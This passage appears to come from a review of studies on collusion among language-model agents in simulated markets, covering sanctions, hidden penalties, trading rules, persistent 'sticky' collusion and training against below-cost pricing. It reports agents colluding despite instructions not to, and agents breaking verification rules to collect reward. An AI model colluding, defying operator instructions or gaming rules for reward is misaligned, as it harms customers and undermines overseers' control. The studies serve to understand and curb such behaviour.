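Sanctions lowered the score for all six pairs. The prohibition had no reliable effect on average. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Prompts also failed to prevent high prices in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding despite instructions not to.

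The sanctions work by making division unprofitable. If *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* its cost and Δπ the extra profit from dividing the market, a firm has no reason to divide when

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

In Lin and colleagues' market, each firm earns 1,800 per round under full division, 356 more than at the Nash outcome. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, so division stops being profitable if it leads to a fine at least 57% of the time. At the 75% rate, the threshold falls to 26%. The threat of a fine alone rarely deterred the firms, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

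The models and their profit goal were the same in every version, so the new rules caused the change in the firms' behaviour. But the result does not show whether the firms had divided the market because of fear of retaliation, differences in cost or early losses. A large enough fine on specialising would give a profit-seeking firm a reason to diversify in each case.

The notices also complicate the comparison because they advised firms every round to "diversify across commodities", while the written prohibition did not. A version with notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice. The lower profits don't prove that prices were lower, since they partly reflect the fines.

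### A warning, a hidden penalty and a new seller

Garra tried three ways to lower prices in the two-firm pricing game. The first warned the agents in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second reduced the profits of firms that overcharged, without telling the agents why. The third added a seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the profitability prompt, which had produced the higher prices.

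| Change | Average price | Nash price | Outcome index | Runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random seller | 1.33 | 1.39 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden penalty equals the regulator's chance of detecting overcharging, multiplied by a running total of the firm's recent overcharges. If two firms keep charging the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 33.7 per period before the penalty but 17.4 after it, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price. The formulas imply that two firms could still profit from colluding at about 1.65, where each would keep 26.9 after the penalty, because the regulator largely ignores small overcharges.

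The agents' prices averaged 1.51, well below the price a well-run cartel would choose under this penalty. So the penalty did more than make monopoly pricing unprofitable. The agents probably tried high prices, saw disappointing profits and lowered them. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they knew about the penalty. If the penalty caused the fall, their original prices were not a fixed habit, because a seller that ignores its profits would not have reacted. But with only seven runs per condition, the difference in prices between the warning and the penalty may be due to chance.

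The random seller lowered prices most, partly through ordinary competition. It gave customers another product to choose from, which reduced the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.39, but the actual price fell by 0.40, five times as much. A seller that picks random prices cannot join a cartel or respond to threats, so its arrival might have broken up collusion. But the end of collusion would not explain why the other two sellers ended below their new Nash price.

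### Eight sets of rules for identical agents

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) kept the agents the same and changed the rules for dealing with traders who cheat. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. The agents bartered, and one could cheat by taking its partner's goods without handing over its own. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own total gain.

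After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, and by round 151 these made up nearly half of all traders. The table shows the average gain of the original agents.

| Added rule | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A program completes the trade for both sides | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and form new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
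| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a contract pays 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

With no added rules, the original agents still gained 283 in the last 50 rounds, only 11% less than in the first 50, so self-interest alone did not destroy this market. Four of the seven added rules left the agents worse off, so rules can do harm even when the agents and their goals stay the same.

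Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable. In a follow-up run, they replaced the programmed cheats with language models that had simple instructions to sabotage the market, and gains under mediation rose by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade, but the rise could also be due to chance, in which case differences of this size could be noise. Only mediation (up 29%), the court (down 30%) and private sanctions (down 43%) differ from the baseline by clearly more than 14%.

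The explanations for the two worst results are also incomplete. Ng and Shen argue that agents left sanctioning to others and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. But if agents had simply ignored the court or the sanctions, they should have done as well as agents in the market without them. Instead, they fell far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. They may have spent too much on punishing one another, or the extra options may have distracted them from trading.

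Unlike the punishments, mediation makes cheating impossible once both sides have handed the trade to the program. It was also ahead before the cheats arrived, so protection against them cannot be its only advantage. Governance, which Ng and Shen adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' sanctions, raised gains by only 7%. Fines that work against market division may not work as well against theft.

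### Resuming a saved history

Agents that have interacted for a long time may keep behaving the same way after the original reason is gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this outside a market. Two agents each check a piece of code, then judge whether the other's check was correct. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the agents can exchange only short messages, which never fit a complete log, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

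A correct verdict earns 10 points, and the work is usually correct, so accepting it usually earns the points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. This is not collusion in Harrington's sense, because each agent earns points for its own correct verdict whatever its partner decides, so neither needs to punish the other.

For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents in which both had accepted twice and saved the agents' full memories. He then resumed each saved history several times, making one change each time. Because all versions of a history start from the same point, differences in how the collusion began cannot explain differences in what happens next.

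The design separates three explanations for why the agents accept. If they are pursuing their current reward, they should stop accepting when the reward ends. If they rely on what they learned earlier, they should keep accepting until they lose their memory. If they are only repeating their last action, they should accept even when the rules and the evidence clearly favor rejecting. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

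| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the colluding. Ending the reward did not stop the collusion, but ending it and erasing the agents' memory did. An operator who removed only the reward might wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

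The penalty was too weak to test whether agents respond to incentives. An agent that accepts correct work without the log earns 10 points and loses 10 to the penalty, so it ends with zero, the same as if it had wrongly rejected the work. An agent that is 95% sure the work is correct gains only one point on average by rejecting it. The audit message, which named the violation, had a larger effect than the penalty alone.

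Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. After the reward ended, the remaining agent still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Removing one offender therefore does little to prevent collusion if the incentive and the other agent's memory remain.

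When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the experienced agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were not just repeating themselves. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough when a full log was unavailable. A small test with GPT-6-Luna supports this. Agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended, and agents that remembered five stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In another small test, which used database searches instead of code, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had ended almost stopped the collusion, so whether collusion persists depends on the task.

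Two attempts to use the design in markets failed. In the pricing game, new GPT-6-Luna firms started above the monopoly price, so replacing a firm ended collusion by making prices even higher. In the double auction from Agrawal and colleagues, sellers whose memory had been erased asked the same price as before because they could still read the public record of past trades.

### Training firms not to sell below cost

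In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five language-model firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm paid 1 per unit plus a fixed 2 per day. Customers compared a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. Firms often undercut each other until they were selling below cost and went bankrupt.

Bankruptcy rates depended heavily on which model ran the firms. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt, but none of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms did. In the failing markets, low prices ended when the surviving firm raised its price to more than three times the unit cost.

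The market's rules also mattered. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were instructed to keep their prices above cost. The cheapest firm can win every customer when all five are visible, but undercutting wins no extra sales if each customer sees only one firm. Restricting comparisons would therefore protect firms, but it would also prevent customers from looking for a better price.

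Karten and colleagues changed the agents instead. Telling agents to keep prices above cost helped when customers saw few firms, but not when customers saw all five. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for results in simulated markets. During training, the share of trained firms that survived rose to 84–99%. Survival among untrained firms in the same markets rose from zero to 68%, probably because they could undercut the trained firms without selling below cost. These markets lasted only 32 days, so the figures aren't comparable with bankruptcy rates over 365 days.

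The trained firms settled on a price near 2. A firm would cover its costs at about 1.33, before a small tax on its cash, if 30 customers arrived each day, each bought one unit, and the five firms shared them equally, selling six units each. The training may have replaced ruinous competition with high prices. Customers pay those prices even when firms ignore their rivals' price cuts and so do nothing to enforce them.

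### Matching the remedy to the cause

A change can work without identifying the cause, but it is more likely to fail if it targets the wrong one.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Suitable change | Change likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced collusion | Rivals answer a forced price cut and make it unprofitable | Make cuts harder to detect, or fine overcharging | Teach sellers more about demand |
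| Fixed habit | The agent acts the same without rivals or at another scale | Retrain it or rewrite its instructions | Hide rivals' prices |
| Misread market | A better offer would pay, but the agent has not learned this | Provide data on offers it has not tried | Ban retaliation |
| Flawed rule | The problem remains with honest, capable agents | Rewrite the rule | Replace the agents |

Better information can make a cartel more effective. The patient GPT-5 mini sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92, which reduced their profits. If they were colluding, teaching them how customers respond to prices would lower their price to 1.92 and make the cartel more profitable.

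Correcting an agent's habit requires changing the agent, and retraining can replace one habit with another. An untrained Qwen3-0.6B model in Tran and Yu's pricing game charged so much that it scored 13 on the price index and earned only 13% of Nash profits. Training against copies of itself brought its price close to the Nash level, but the model had only learned to apply a fixed markup of 0.50. A fine would not correct this kind of seller either, if its pricing rule does not depend on profit.

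Training against a rival that kept undercutting sometimes taught Tran and Yu's model to enforce high prices, so an operator who used such a rival to teach a model to compete could get the opposite result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that the way pricing agents are deployed also affects how stable their coordination on high prices is.

When sellers misread the market, a penalty may lower prices without correcting the mistake. Garra's penalty requires a regulator to calculate the Nash price, which means knowing the firms' costs and how customers respond to prices. A regulator with this information could instead show sellers what a lower price would earn. This would help a seller that had wrongly given up on lower prices, but not one that expected retaliation.

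Some market rules cause losses that better agents cannot fully recover. In Chupilkin's bargaining market, random pairing loses some of the gains from trade even when every trader is honest. Retraining the traders would not recover that loss, but letting those who fail to reach a deal look for new partners could.

A second market in *Agent Bazaar* has a similar flaw. A dishonest seller of used cars operates under several names. When a name's rating falls below 0.3, the seller replaces it with a new one rated 0.8. Karten and colleagues trained a buyer to recognise these offers, which raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, but the seller could still replace each name that buyers learned to avoid. Giving new names a lower starting rating would address the loophole directly, although it would also make it harder for honest newcomers to sell.
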